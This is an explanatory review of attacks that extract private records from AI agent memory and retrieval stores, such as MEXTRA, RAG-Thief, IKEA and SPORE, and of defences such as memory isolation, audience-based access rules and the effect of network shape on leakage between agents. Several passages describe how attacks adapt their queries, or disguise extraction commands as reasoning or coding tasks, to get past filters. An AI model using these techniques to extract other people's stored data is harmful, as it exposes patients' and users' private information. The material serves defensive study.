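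An attacker who knows the similarity measure can retrieve more records. The researchers varied the length of their messages when the agent used edit distance, and added words from different topics, such as types of product, when it used cosine similarity. With 50 messages to the shopping agent, this raised the number of different records retrieved from 58 to 79 for edit distance and from 35 to 84 for cosine similarity. The agent did not output all of the extra records, partly because the added words weakened the command.

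Replacing GPT-4o with Llama 3 70B on the shopping agent cut the number of extracted requests from 26 to 17. This is weak evidence that Llama protects data better, because Llama completed only 8% of ordinary shopping tasks, compared with around 40% for GPT-4o.

### From a test store to a working one

A clinic's store could hold far more than 500 records. If it held 100,000 and each message retrieved four (k = 4), extracting half of them would take 12,500 messages with no repeats, or about 17,300 with random retrieval. Tests on 500 records can't show whether an attacker could keep finding new ones for that long.

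The memory stores in these tests also stayed fixed, whereas a working agent keeps saving new records. It might save the attack messages, and because these resemble one another, later attack messages could retrieve them instead of patients' records. Merging and deleting records would change the results too. The test records were short requests from research datasets, and a model may handle a long note about a named patient differently.

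Coverage also doesn't measure how easily an attacker can get one particular person's record. Someone who knows that Ms Adeyemi had knee surgery can ask about the surgery, and the size of the store hardly matters if her note is the closest match. The MEXTRA experiments counted the extracted records but did not test whether an attacker could choose which ones to extract.

### Attacks that learn from earlier answers

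Most techniques for extracting stored memories come from research on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers questions using passages retrieved from a collection of documents. In 2024 Zeng and colleagues showed that hand-written prompts could make such systems reveal private data, and Zhenting Qi and colleagues extended the work to more configurations. In both studies the attacker prepared the messages in advance. Qi's group, for example, took its anchors, the text meant to trigger retrieval, from a public set of questions.

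Later attacks use each reply to choose the next message. *Pirates of the RAG* (2024), by Di Maio and colleagues, automated the process with a freely available language model and aimed to extract as much of a private collection as possible. RAG-Thief (2024), by Jiang and colleagues, uses a language model to predict the text before and after a passage it has already extracted, then builds its next queries around those predictions. This suits long documents that the operator has cut into pieces, since the text on either side of a passage is probably in the collection too. It would help less with a store of separate one-line facts. *SNAPRAG* (2026) replaces the attacker's language model with a query-generating algorithm that needs less computation.

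*Connect the Dots* (2026) distinguishes these explicit attacks, which openly tell the system to repeat text, from implicit attacks, which ask ordinary questions and reconstruct the collection from the answers. The best-known implicit attack is IKEA, which Wang, Qu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Silent Leaks*. IKEA starts from the collection's subject and a list of related concepts, and asks a natural question about one of them. If the system refuses or gives an unrelated answer, IKEA becomes less likely to pick similar concepts. After a useful answer, it looks for a new concept close to that answer but as far as possible from the last question. It abandons a line of questioning when the questions or answers start to repeat.

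Wang, Qu and colleagues compared the attacks on a collection of medical conversations, allowing each attack 256 questions. By their measure, IKEA extracted new documents with 87% of its retrieval slots and RAG-Thief with 29%. But IKEA's output overlapped with the original wording by only 28%, compared with 53% for RAG-Thief. IKEA therefore recovers the content of documents more than their exact wording, which is enough for a competitor who wants to rebuild a medical advice service and could be enough to reveal that a patient takes a certain drug. However, an answer about how doctors usually treat migraine can score well without revealing anything about a patient.

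### Repeating the attacks on newer models

The original studies used different models, collections and definitions of success. To compare the attacks fairly, *LeakDojo* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) ran six of them on the same systems with 200 messages each. The table shows how many different passages leaked from a medical collection, as a percentage of the most that 200 messages could have extracted, not of the whole collection.

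| Attack | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | 37.0% | 35.9% | 0.2% |
| Qi and colleagues, with new machine-written queries | 40.5% | 25.6% | 38.6% |
| *Pirates of the RAG* | 50.1% | 43.8% | 14.0% |
| RAG-Thief | 17.7% | 5.5% | 39.2% |
| IKEA | 8.3% | 14.2% | 5.5% |

No attack was best on all three models, and the simple prompts from 2024 still worked on two of them. Attacks that adapted to earlier answers did not always extract more. IKEA did much worse than in its original test, probably in part because this study looked for passages whose wording reappeared in the answers.

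The study also found that leakage was roughly the rate at which messages retrieved new passages multiplied by the rate at which the model complied. For *Pirates of the RAG* on GPT-5.1, these rates were 49.0% and 84.0%, which gives 41.2%, close to the measured 43.8%. The same relation explains why results differ so much between models. When the researchers used Zeng's prompt on a collection of company emails, retrieval was nearly identical with Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3 235B, but Gemini leaked text in response to 88.5% of the messages and Qwen in response to 0.5%.

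Among the models tested, those that followed instructions better tended to leak more (a correlation of 0.58). Software that rewrites users' queries to improve the search also increased retrieval, because it improved the attacker's queries.

Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, also found IKEA less efficient than its inventors had. Across four collections, 24.5% of the records it retrieved were new, compared with 60.9% for DGEA, an attack that assembles often meaningless text to reach unexplored parts of the embedding space. But DGEA depends on the attacker knowing which embedding model the system uses, and it retrieved far less when the researchers gave the attacker a different one. Zhang, Dong and colleagues also measured low retrieval for DGEA, at 5% to 17% of the maximum.

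Qi, Sahu and colleagues improved all six attacks they tested by making each new message differ from both earlier messages and the text already extracted, which raised IKEA's rate to 35.5%. They also found that attacks recovered more private information per word when the collection held short structured facts instead of whole documents. Agent memories often hold such facts because services like Amazon's extract them from conversations.

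*SPORE* (Cui, Yue and colleagues, 2026) retested MEXTRA itself, but more narrowly. It adapted the MEXTRA prompt to recent models and used 560 test cases involving secrets such as bank account numbers. (Gao and colleagues gave the same name to an unrelated attack that works through a hostile tool.) Each secret was placed directly in the context, so the test measured only whether the model would reveal it. The MEXTRA prompt never worked on Claude Opus 4.6. On GPT-5.4, it succeeded in 19.6% of cases on the first attempt and in 53.8% within five attempts. On the three other models, the first-attempt success rate was below 4%.

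Cui and colleagues' own attack often got past those refusals. It presents the secret as harmless data and has the model output it with small changes, which the attacker then reverses. It succeeded at the first attempt in 70.4% of cases on Claude Opus 4.6 and 69.5% on GPT-5.4. A case counted as a success if the real secret was among at most 20 candidates, so an attacker would still need a way to test them. A login page might work for account numbers, but there is no such test for a sentence in a medical note.

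### Defences that leave the store shared

An operator who keeps a single store can try to stop the attack at the incoming message, the search or the reply. Many systems use a second language model to block messages that seem to ask for stored text. In Zhang, Dong and colleagues' test on a financial collection with DeepSeek-V3, such a filter reduced leakage under an attack based on Qi's 2024 work from 57.5% to 0.2%. But when the researchers disguised the command as part of a reasoning or programming task, the same attack leaked 59.6% with the filter on. Adding a second filter, which blocked replies that closely matched the retrieved text, reduced this to 26.5%.

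The studies disagree about whether input filters stop IKEA. Wang, Qu and colleagues found that a combination of three input defences blocked RAG-Thief completely but had almost no effect on IKEA. IKEA also got past Qi, Sahu and colleagues' filter. However, Zhang, Dong and colleagues' filter cut it from 13.6% to 0.3%. Their framework treats every attack as an anchor plus a command to repeat text, which may have made IKEA's questions easier to recognise.

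Checking a whole series of questions did not solve the problem either. Wang, Qu and colleagues trained a detector on sequences of messages and set it to flag no more than 1% of ordinary users. It caught every RAG-Thief attack but only 3% of IKEA attacks. When allowed to flag 10% of ordinary users, it caught 24% of IKEA attacks.

Operators can also instruct the model not to reveal retrieved text. This takes almost no effort, and Qi, Sahu and colleagues found that it made most explicit attacks less effective. Its effect depends heavily on the model and the attack. When Cui and colleagues added a defensive instruction, their attack's success rate fell from 35.0% to 3.2% on Qwen 3.6 Plus, but only from 69.5% to 66.3% on GPT-5.4. *From Assistant to Double Agent* (2026), a study of attacks on a personal assistant, also found that such instructions reduced extraction from long-term memory but did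 not stop it.

A minimum similarity score works earlier, by keeping poor matches out of the context. In Qi, Sahu and colleagues' tests, a threshold of 0.3 on cosine similarity greatly reduced the yield of attacks that use random or artificial text. The yield fell less for IKEA and another attack that builds on extracted passages, because their questions resemble the stored records. Raising the threshold to 0.5 or 0.7 stopped nearly all extraction, but the system also missed many records that ordinary users needed. When Wang, Qu and colleagues mixed unrelated documents into the search results, IKEA's yield on one collection fell from 61% to 13%, but the system's accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 94% to zero.

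The operator can instead change what the store contains. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* compared storing users' own words with storing key facts or one-sentence summaries, using 500 chat histories with planted random codes. When the memory held the original words, raising the number of retrieved entries from 1 to 6 on Gemma 3 12B increased correct answers about the user from 46% to 66%, but also increased extraction from 47% to about 90%. Storing key facts instead of the original words cut average extraction from 73% to 29% and lowered correct answers by only about five percentage points.

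A medical record would probably be less protected than that result suggests, because a summary of a patient's history tends to drop a detail like a random code but should keep Ms Adeyemi's medication. The experiment also used separate chat histories, so it tested whether a secret survived summarization, not whether one user could reach another's records.

Removing names and other identifying details before storage is a more direct attempt to protect the patient's identity. The MEXTRA paper suggests this but does not test it, and warns that it may make old requests less useful as examples. It also suits some agents better than others. A healthcare agent can still use a request with the patient's number removed as an example of how to write a database query, but a scheduling assistant needs the patient's identity to move a knee check-up.

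Limiting the number of messages would slow bulk extraction. If each message retrieves three records (k = 3), an account limited to 20 messages a day can extract at most 60 records a day, and fewer if the search returns repeats. An attacker with ten accounts could extract up to 600 a day. None of these experiments tested such limits against someone who spreads the attack over many accounts or several months.

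A limit also does little to protect a patient if the attacker already knows what to ask. If Mr Lind suspects that Ms Adeyemi takes medication for depression, a single message about low mood could retrieve her note. To keep her note out of the context, the software has to exclude other patients' records before it ranks the matches.

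## What memory isolation is and what it guarantees

Memory isolation works by matching labels. Each stored record and each request has a label, and the software returns a record only if the two labels match. Rewording the message cannot retrieve a record whose label doesn't match.

*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses "isolation" for a wider set of barriers, including those around tools, program execution and messages between agents. Memory isolation controls only what passes from the store into the context. How much it protects depends largely on whether the label stands for a user, an agent, a session, an organisation or an audience.

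### Users, agents, sessions and organisations

Isolation by organisation is the coarsest kind. AWS's *Enforcing tenant isolation* sets the goal of preventing one tenant, or customer organisation, from accessing another's resources. This protects the clinic from a dental practice that rents the same software, but it doesn't protect the clinic's patients from each other. Isolation by session, the narrowest kind, keeps every conversation separate. This suits a one-off support request, but the assistant forgets between conversations that Ms Adeyemi prefers mornings.

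The choice between users and agents is harder, because one agent may serve many users and one user may deal with many agents. Suppose the clinic's scheduler wrote example records 1 to 4 and its billing agent wrote record 5, the note that Mr Lind pays by direct debit. The table shows which records each agent could search under different labels.

| Label that must match | Scheduler, working for Mr Lind | Billing agent, working for Ms Adeyemi |
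|---|---|---|
| Organisation | All five | All five |
| Agent | 1, 2, 3 and 4, three of them hers | 5, which is his |
| User | 4 and 5 | 1, 2 and 3, including her medication |
| User and agent | 4 | None yet |
| Session | Only the current conversation | Only the current conversation |

Isolation by agent does not keep Mr Lind's records apart from Ms Adeyemi's when they talk to the same scheduler, because all the scheduler's records have the same label. *Partition Memories by Entity*, a tutorial from Mem0, a company that sells memory software, gives the example of a travel agent whose memory holds the preferences of a customer called Cam. A search that matches only the agent and the application returns that Cam avoids shellfish and prefers boutique hotels. The tutorial describes this as the agent's own memory, but it is about a named customer, and the same search run for the next customer would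 return it too.

Isolation by user solves that problem but still lets one agent read what another stored about the same user. In the same tutorial, the travel company adds a second agent that recommends food, and when that agent searches by Cam's user label, it gets his hotel preferences. Sharing hotel preferences is harmless, but at the clinic, the same filter would give the billing agent the note about Ms Adeyemi's depression medication, which is exposure even if the agent never mentions it.

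The tutorial's solution is to search by agent, application and session, without a user label. This excludes other customers' records only because the session belongs to Cam. If a developer removed the session label so that the food agent could remember earlier menus, the search would return every customer's records with that agent.

Requiring both a user label and an agent label handles both cases, but not every product supports this directly. According to Mem0's *Entity-Scoped Memory*, when a memory has both labels, the service stores a separate record for each, so a search that requires both returns nothing. Amazon's service uses paths instead. AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls* gives the example of a support agent whose path contains the user's identifier, so that each user has a separate partition within that agent's memory.

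Consumer assistants mostly divide memory by account. Gao and colleagues reviewed the vendors' documentation and report that ChatGPT ties every memory to the logged-in account, and that Claude never shares an account's stored memories with other users. In company workspaces, members can share particular chats but can't automatically read each other's history, according to OpenAI's *Managing data sharing and privacy in ChatGPT Business*.

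One account may cover more than one person, or more than one part of a person's life. A couple who share a login also share the memories stored under it. According to OpenAI's *Memory FAQ (Business Version)*, people who merge a personal account into a company workspace merge their memories too, so a health detail from a private chat could come up while they are working.

### Separate stores and filtered searches

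An operator can give each user a separate store, or keep everyone's records in one store and filter every search by user. With separate stores, a search of Ms Adeyemi's store can't return Mr Lind's record even if a developer forgets a filter, and the operator can delete a user's memory by deleting one store. But the operator has to run a store for every user, and software that opens the wrong store still discloses everything in it.

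Filters are cheaper and make it easier to share some records on purpose. Gao and colleagues report that Mem0 keeps all its customers' memories in the same physical storage and separates them by filtering on their labels. This design requires every way of reading the store to apply the filter, because a search that skips it can return another customer's records even if they are labeled correctly.

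The database company Neo4j warns in its agent memory documentation, *Associate memory with users and select scoped reads*, that its multi-tenant setting requires a user identifier for certain writes but does not limit all reads to that user. A developer who turned the setting on and assumed it covered everything could have correctly labeled records and still show one user's records to another.

Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, found a similar fault in a working product. They tested MemClaw, a commercial memory service that some of them had helped to build, through the same interface its customers use. They wanted every read to satisfy one condition:

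record w appears in agent a's results ⇒ a is entitled to see w

Organisations stayed separate throughout. Within an organisation, however, an agent could retrieve another agent's record by its identifier, because that read path checked only the organisation. An operator who had tested only the search function would have missed this flaw, which the developers fixed during the study.

The order of searching and filtering also matters. Margalit and colleagues describe a design that finds similar records first and then removes the forbidden ones. In the clinic's example with k = 2, Ms Adeyemi's message would retrieve Mr Lind's record 4 and her own record 2. The filter would then remove record 4 and leave only record 2, so the assistant would not see that she prefers mornings. None of Mr Lind's data enters her context, but if she could count the results, she could infer from the missing one that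 somebody else's record matched her question.

*Authorization Before Context* (Liu, 2026) describes a personal assistant that largely avoids both problems. Its long-term search includes the permissions in the query, so it picks the k results only from records that the current viewers are allowed to see. Its lookup function gives the same "not found" result whether a record is missing or off limits.

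Mem0's documentation gives conflicting descriptions of how a filter works. According to its reference page, a search by user label alone skips records that also have an application or session label. In its tutorial, the same kind of search returns records that have these extra labels. A developer would need to check what the service actually does.

Isolation also has to cover more than searches. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) lists retrieval, consolidation, publication, deletion and audit. Consolidation is the easiest to overlook. If the clinic's background process runs over the whole store, it might merge Ms Adeyemi's knee check-up and Mr Lind's hip check-up into one record about patients recovering from surgery, and no single patient's label would be right for it.

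### Where the label on a request comes from

A filter can't keep patients' records separate if the request has the wrong label. Suppose the model fills in the patient identifier in the scheduler's search tool. Mr Lind could claim to be calling on behalf of Ms Adeyemi, or a web page could mention her name in a hidden instruction. If the model then entered her identifier, the filter would work as designed and return her records instead of his.

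LangChain's guide for its widely used agent framework, *How to pass run time values to tools*, therefore warns developers against letting the model control the user ID. The model may choose what to search for, but the application should determine which user's records it searches.

The identifier usually comes from the login service, which issues a signed token that identifies the patient when they sign in. AWS's *Introducing and applying tenant context* describes passing this token through the system so that each component can apply the right policy. In one multi-tenant AWS example, the token contains the clinic's identifier and the person's role. The program reads these values from the token and attaches them to the search, so nothing in the conversation can change them. MemClaw applies the same principle to agents. According to Margalit and colleagues, its gateway discards any agent identity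 the caller supplies and inserts the one tied to the caller's credentials.

Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) give a general reason for this in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*. They compare the model to an untrusted user of a computer, and the program that runs the model to the kernel, the part of an operating system that decides which files a user may open. An operating system doesn't rely on users to enforce their own permissions. The researchers examined four open-source agents, including the popular OpenClaw, and found that all four enforced file access at the same privilege level as the code that processed incoming text. Security advice in the agents' instruction files was weaker still, because the model could disregard it after reading other text.

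Amazon's service adds a check behind the application. The agent's role lets it read certain paths, and according to AWS, the service refuses a request for any other path, even if the agent constructs it by mistake. This works well for isolating agents from each other. But a scheduler that serves every patient needs permission to read every patient's path, so the check would not stop a request with the wrong patient's identifier. To catch that mistake, the clinic would have to issue narrower permissions for each request.

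### How isolation limits the damage

Even if an attacker takes over an agent, isolation limits how many records they can reach. Suppose a group of clinics runs ten agents, each with 200 records. If all ten agents share one store, an attacker who takes over one of them can reach all 2,000 records. If each agent can read only its own partition, the attacker can reach 200.

Most teams need some shared records, which increases the number an attacker can reach. If each agent put 50 of its 200 records in a shared area, that area would hold 500 records. The attacker could reach those and the 150 left in the compromised agent's own partition, or 650 in total. These figures also assume that the other nine agents do not pass on their records when the compromised one asks for them.

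A second label that identifies the patient can help further, depending on what the attacker controls. If the 200 records belong to 20 patients with ten records each, an attacker who controls one patient's conversation can reach only that patient's ten. But an attacker who controls the agent's program can reach all 200 by requesting each patient's records in turn, unless the permissions change with each request.

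The same partitions limit how far false records spread. AWS recommends them mainly for this reason, and describes shared memory as the shortest path from one affected session to all the others. A poisoned record can influence all ten agents if they share a store, but only the agent that saved it if the store is partitioned.

### Non-interference

Complete isolation between users would satisfy a property called non-interference, which means that nothing one user does can affect what another sees. To define it, take the full history H of everything users have done, and let H₋ᵤ be the same history with all of user u's actions removed. User u does not interfere with user v if, for every history and every output o that v might see,

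Pr[o | H] = Pr[o | H₋ᵤ]

The definition uses probabilities because a model can answer the same question differently each time. At the clinic, non-interference requires that removing every message Ms Adeyemi sent would leave each possible answer to Mr Lind exactly as likely as before. This is stricter than secrecy. If her preference for mornings made the assistant offer him earlier appointments, that would violate non-interference even though he learned nothing about her.

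In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) claim that SEAgent, a system that controls what agents may do with their tools, keeps each user's state independent of every other user's. SEAgent keeps a separate context and memory for each user, and a separate graph of how information has moved between agents and tools. The researchers argue that the model's actions and responses for a user depend only on that user's context and memory, and that the graph depends only on those actions and that memory.

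Their attack tests show why separate contexts matter as well as separate memories. In a simulated smart home, they put a guest's instruction into the same context as the owner's request. The guest could often get the front door open, even when the model had been trained to resist such instructions as a defence.

The argument for SEAgent covers the data inside the agent system, but users also share things outside it. If Ms Adeyemi books the last morning appointment, Mr Lind sees a shorter list of free times, as he should. A document collection that both of them can add to, or a model trained on both their conversations, would also carry information between them. Anyone claiming non-interference therefore has to specify which shared resources the claim excludes.

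### Whether isolation makes extraction impossible

Gao and colleagues write that strict isolation has led to a common but mistaken belief that long-term memory is safe from extraction. The belief rests on three premises:

1. A query retrieves only the records of the person who sent it.
2. Retrieval is the only route by which a record can reach another party.
3. Nobody but the owner receives the agent's outputs.

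If all three premises are true, the conclusion follows, because a record can leave only through retrieval, retrieval happens only on the owner's behalf, and the result goes only to the owner. The dispute is therefore about whether the premises hold in real systems.

The premise about queries stops attacks such as MEXTRA when the attacker is another user. Mr Lind would retrieve only his own records whether he sent 30 messages or 30,000. Gao and colleagues agree that isolation makes such extraction impossible by construction. For the premise to hold, the login has to identify the right person, the software has to label each record correctly, and every read path has to apply the filter. A stolen password defeats this protection because it gives the attacker the victim's label.

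Even a correct label identifies only the account a record came from, not the person it describes. If Ms Adeyemi mentions her brother's illness while arranging a lift to the clinic, the note about him goes into her memory. He has no control over the note, and isolation protects it only as long as she is the one making requests through her account.

The premise about routes fails if the same information exists anywhere the filter does not cover. Training on the clinic's logs would put that information in the model's weights. Caches, logs and summaries hold further copies, and an agent may repeat a record in a message to another agent. The premise holds only if the operator keeps memory contents out of training and applies the same access rules to every copy.

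The premise about outputs fails most easily because agents do more than answer their users. An appointment request that mentions Ms Adeyemi's surgery gives the booking company part of her stored memory, even though the filter worked correctly. Gao and colleagues developed an attack in which a hostile tool exploits this route.

A private chatbot can come close to meeting all three conditions if it has no outside tools and its provider protects its copies of the conversations and doesn't train on them. Even then, the condition about outputs fails if several people read the same conversation.

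### Matching records to their audience

A personal assistant may talk to its owner alone, exchange messages with the owner's contacts and take part in group chats. User labels don't suit this well, because a record labeled "Bob" doesn't show whether Bob shared the information privately or in front of a group.

Liu proposes labelling each record with its audience, meaning everyone who was present when the assistant recorded it. The record may enter a later context only if every current viewer belonged to that audience. If V(C) is the set of people who can see the current conversation C, and Aud(F) is the audience of record F, the rule is

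V(C) ⊆ Aud(F)

Suppose the owner has told the assistant privately about a job search. The assistant learned from a chat with Bob that he wants a pay rise, and from a chat with Alice that she plans to take leave. All three discussed a project deadline in a group chat. The owner has other contacts too, so none of these records is public.

| Who can see the current conversation | Job search {owner} | Pay rise {owner, Bob} | Leave {owner, Alice} | Deadline {owner, Bob, Alice} |
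|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner only | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Owner and Bob | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Owner and Alice | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Owner, Bob and Alice | No | No | No | Yes |
| Unknown | No | No | No | No |

A search by user label would make Bob's pay rise available whenever Bob was in the conversation, so Alice might read about it in the group chat. The audience rule excludes the pay rise because Alice was not there when Bob brought it up, but still lets the assistant recall the group's deadline when talking to Bob alone. If the software can't determine who is present, it allows only public records, since anyone might be there.

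The rule also limits where planted text can go. If Bob writes something false in his private chat, the record keeps that chat's audience, even if he writes that others may see it. Alice's conversations can't retrieve the record, but the owner's can, and the rule doesn't remove the poisoned memory.

This strictness makes the assistant less useful in groups. If the owner tells Bob about a holiday in one chat and Alice in another, the assistant has two records, and neither covers both people. It can't use either record in a group chat with Bob and Alice, although everyone there knows about the holiday. If a fourth person joins the group, the assistant also loses access to the deadline. Liu accepts this because the software would have to interpret the records to work out who already knows what, and a mistake could disclose something private.

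Liu tested the rule on 79 synthetic scenarios, including attempts to extract information from the assistant, ambiguous groups and poisoned records. In all 79, forbidden records stayed out of the context and permitted records remained available. Liu acknowledges that the absence of leaks follows from the design. The rule compares sets before the model sees anything, so a persuasive message can't influence it. The unprotected systems in the comparison included the forbidden records by definition, so their results don't show how often a real product would leak.

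The tests are more informative about whether the software applies the rule everywhere. Liu audited the recent-message buffer, the long-term store and a knowledge graph, which is a database of people, things and the links between them. A summary in the graph could combine facts from several audiences without recording where each came from, so the assistant withholds these summaries from everyone except the owner. The audit covered the graph, but the 79 scenarios did not put test records in it. The design also depends on the messaging platform correctly reporting who is in a conversation.

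The closest earlier system that Liu identifies is Collaborative Memory, which Rezazadeh and colleagues published in 2025. Like Liu's system, it keeps a shared store, tracks where records came from and filters them before building the context. But it decides access from a graph of permissions linking users, agents and resources, and assumes that graph is correct. Liu's system instead reads the participant list from the messaging platform. According to Liu, Collaborative Memory can also remove parts of a record, whereas the audience rule admits or excludes the whole record.

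Each approach suits different groups. A doctor who joined a clinic this week was not present for any of Ms Adeyemi's earlier conversations, so the audience rule would hide all of them. A permission graph could give the doctor access on the first day, but somebody has to keep it up to date and remove that access when the doctor leaves. A group chat among friends has nobody to do this work, and the software usually has only the list of members to determine who should have access.

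### What agents gain and lose by sharing

Complete separation also prevents agents from learning things that would help everyone. If the scheduler discovers that the booking service rejects phone numbers with spaces, it would have to rediscover this for every patient. In *AIM*, Hasan and Vesal (2026) argue that memory systems limited to individual users lose this kind of common knowledge, and they propose a memory with private and shared parts. AWS also accepts shared partitions for product information or a team's work, as long as the operator sets them up deliberately and specifies which agents can use them.

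The difficulty is deciding which records are general. In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an agent treats one user's habits as facts for everyone. In one of their examples, a user asks how many patients there were "last year" and explains that this means the past 12 months. The agent saves the exchange. When another user later asks the same question about the calendar year, the agent answers 2 instead of the correct 0, even though nobody attacked the system and the saved definition was right for the first user.

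The researchers call this unintentional cross-user contamination and measured it in two research agents, both on GPT-4o. One was EHRAgent, the health records agent from the MEXTRA experiments, which they tested on two hospital datasets, MIMIC-III and eICU. The other was an assistant in a simulated Slack workspace, where users share one continuous history. They wrote 34 harmless conventions, such as rounding costs or counting each patient only once. They paired each convention with up to three related tasks for another user and ran each task three times. The table shows how often the convention changed the other user's result.

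| System and data | Conventions tested | Results changed | Results changed after cleaning the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent, MIMIC-III | 11 | 59.6% | 41% |
| EHRAgent, eICU | 14 | 70.7% | 33% |
| Slack assistant | 9 | 57.4% | 6% |

These rates of 57% to 71% estimate how often an agent goes wrong when a conflicting convention is already in its memory. The researchers designed each convention to cause an error if the agent reused it, chose related tasks, and kept only tasks that the agent completed correctly without the convention. The rates therefore don't show how often such conflicts arise, and they don't describe commercial products or ordinary use. The samples were also small, with at most 81 runs on Slack.

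The experiment is close to a direct test of non-interference, because it compares the same request with and without another user's earlier conversation. Both agents failed. The shared memory changed later users' answers, and they often had no way to notice, though they did not necessarily learn anything private. On eICU, 98% of the failures were confident wrong answers rather than error messages. On MIMIC-III, which has a more complicated database, the share was 59% because the borrowed code failed to run more often.

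Yang and colleagues also tried having a language model remove personal conventions from each record before the agent saved it. This nearly solved the problem on Slack, where the records were plain conversation. It worked less well for EHRAgent, whose records include the code that solved the earlier task. The model deleted the sentence asking for rounded costs but left the rounding in the code. The agent then copied the rounding for the next user.

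Filtering memory by user would have kept these conventions out, but it would also have excluded the worked examples that are the reason for sharing EHRAgent's memory. Systems that try to share useful records while restricting others are still unreliable. *GateMem* (2026), a benchmark in which people with different roles and relationships share one memory, tests whether an agent can answer useful questions, respect access rights and forget deleted records. It found current designs brittle in this setting, even those that did well on ordinary memory tests.

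### Telling a crossed record from an invented one

When someone reports that an assistant has revealed another user's data, the assistant's answer alone may not show whether isolation failed. Mem0's tutorial opens with a travel company that uses a single shared memory, so a recruiter's nut allergy ends up in another customer's dinner reservation. To that customer, this would look the same as the model inventing an allergy, as language models sometimes do when filling in forms.

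Finding a matching record doesn't settle the matter. Suppose the assistant tells Mr Lind that he had knee surgery, which he did not, and the clinic has 1,000 other patients. If one patient in 100 has had knee surgery, the probability that at least one of them matches an invented claim is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.996%

The clinic would almost certainly find a patient who fits, even if the assistant made up the whole answer. If the answer contained a combination of details that fits one person in a million, the probability of a chance match would be about 0.1%, and a crossed record would be a much better explanation. The person who reports the problem usually can't make this comparison, because it requires access to other people's records. The clinic can't show him the matching record without disclosing another patient's information.

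The best evidence is the exact context the model read before it answered. Liu's assistant saves a copy, with each record linked to its source and audience. If the context contains Ms Adeyemi's knee surgery under her label, the record crossed the isolation boundary. If the context doesn't mention knees, the claim didn't come from the memory search, and the model either made it up or reproduced something from its training data. Repeating the search later is less reliable because the software may have merged, changed or deleted the record by then. The saved contexts contain the same private data as the memory, so they need the same protection.

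An operator can also look for crossed records before a customer reports one. It can create 1,000 test accounts, store a different random ten-digit code in each, and question the assistant from the other accounts. A ten-digit number made up by the assistant has a one in ten million chance of matching any of the codes, so even one match would be strong evidence of a fault. The test has to cover every read path, including summaries and direct lookups, because a code that never appears in search results may still come out through another path.

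## Leakage between agents with separate memories

A private store for each agent stops one agent from searching another's records. But agents that work as a team have to exchange messages, which can carry records from one agent's memory to another's.

### How a record crosses

Suppose the clinic's scheduler and billing agent have separate stores, and the billing agent's store contains no health information. Ms Adeyemi asks the scheduler to move her knee check-up and confirm that her insurance covers the new date. The scheduler retrieves all three of her records from its store, including the one about her depression medication. It then sends the billing agent a delegation message asking it to check the insurance, with the three records copied in as background. The billing agent reads the message, checks the insurance and saves the exchange in its own store.

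Memory isolation didn't check the text that moved from the scheduler's context to the billing agent's, so the medication note is now stored twice, the second time under the billing agent's label. If the billing agent retrieves its copy next month, the filter will have worked correctly, because the record belongs to that agent. Deleting the scheduler's copy doesn't remove the billing agent's copy.

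*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a case from an audit of healthcare workflows. A scheduling agent produced an appointment confirmation with nothing improper in it, but sent the patient's complete medical record in a message to a verification agent.

### Distance and network shape

In *Topology Matters*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested how far private data travels through a team of agents. In their experiment, MAMA, they gave four, five or six agents a harmless question to answer together, such as what purpose the unique identifier on an adoption certificate serves. One agent, the target, had an invented certificate in its private memory, with a child's name, date of birth and identifier, none of which the team needed. Another agent, the attacker, was told to be curious and collect as much information as it could. The researchers avoided telling it openly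 to steal data because models often refused. The remaining agents simply cooperated.

In each of up to ten rounds, every agent read the latest messages from its neighbours in the network, then wrote a new message and a memory note of at most 100 words. An item counted as leaked if the attacker's last message contained it or if a language model could reliably infer it from that message. The tests covered 104 private items and 25 questions, and the researchers ran each arrangement three times.

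The experiments compared six network shapes. In a complete network, every agent exchanges messages with every other. A circle gives each agent two neighbours, and a chain is a circle with one link missing. A star sends everything through a central hub, and a star-ring adds links between neighbouring outer agents. A tree branches out from one agent at the top. The table shows the percentage of private items that reached the attacker.

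| Shape | Llama 3.1 70B, 4 agents | Llama 3.1 70B, 5 agents | Llama 3.1 70B, 6 agents | DeepSeek-V3.1, 6 agents | GPT-4o, 6 agents | GPT-4o mini, 6 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 29.7% | 29.0% | 25.3% | 18.7% | 4.5% | 4.3% |
| Star-ring | 25.8% | 20.7% | 23.6% | 15.0% | 2.6% | 3.2% |
| Star | 24.3% | 22.5% | 23.2% | 16.4% | 2.2% | 4.1% |
| Circle | 24.4% | 18.1% | 17.0% | 12.8% | 3.3% | 3.7% |
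| Chain | 19.2% | 16.0% | 13.0% | 11.5% | 2.2% | 4.1% |
| Tree | 17.5% | 6.8% | 15.1% | 12.4% | 2.4% | 5.3% |

Llama and DeepSeek leaked most in the complete network and least in the chain or the tree. The two GPT models leaked so little that their ranking of network shapes by leakage is unreliable. With six GPT-4o mini agents, the tree leaked most.

Most of the differences between shapes come from distance, the number of links between the target and the attacker. The next table sorts the six-agent Llama results by distance, regardless of shape.

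| Links between target and attacker | Placements tested | Average leaked | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 26.2% | 21.8–30.8% |
| 2 | 9 | 13.2% | 7.1–15.7% |
| 3 | 5 | 5.3% | 3.5–6.4% |
| 4 | 4 | 3.8% | 2.2–4.8% |
| 5 | 1 | 1.3% | – |

Neighbours leaked at similar rates in every network shape, and a complete network leaks more on average because all its agents are neighbours. The figure for the five-agent tree is low because none of the tested placements put the attacker next to the target. The researchers tested only a third of the possible placements in trees.

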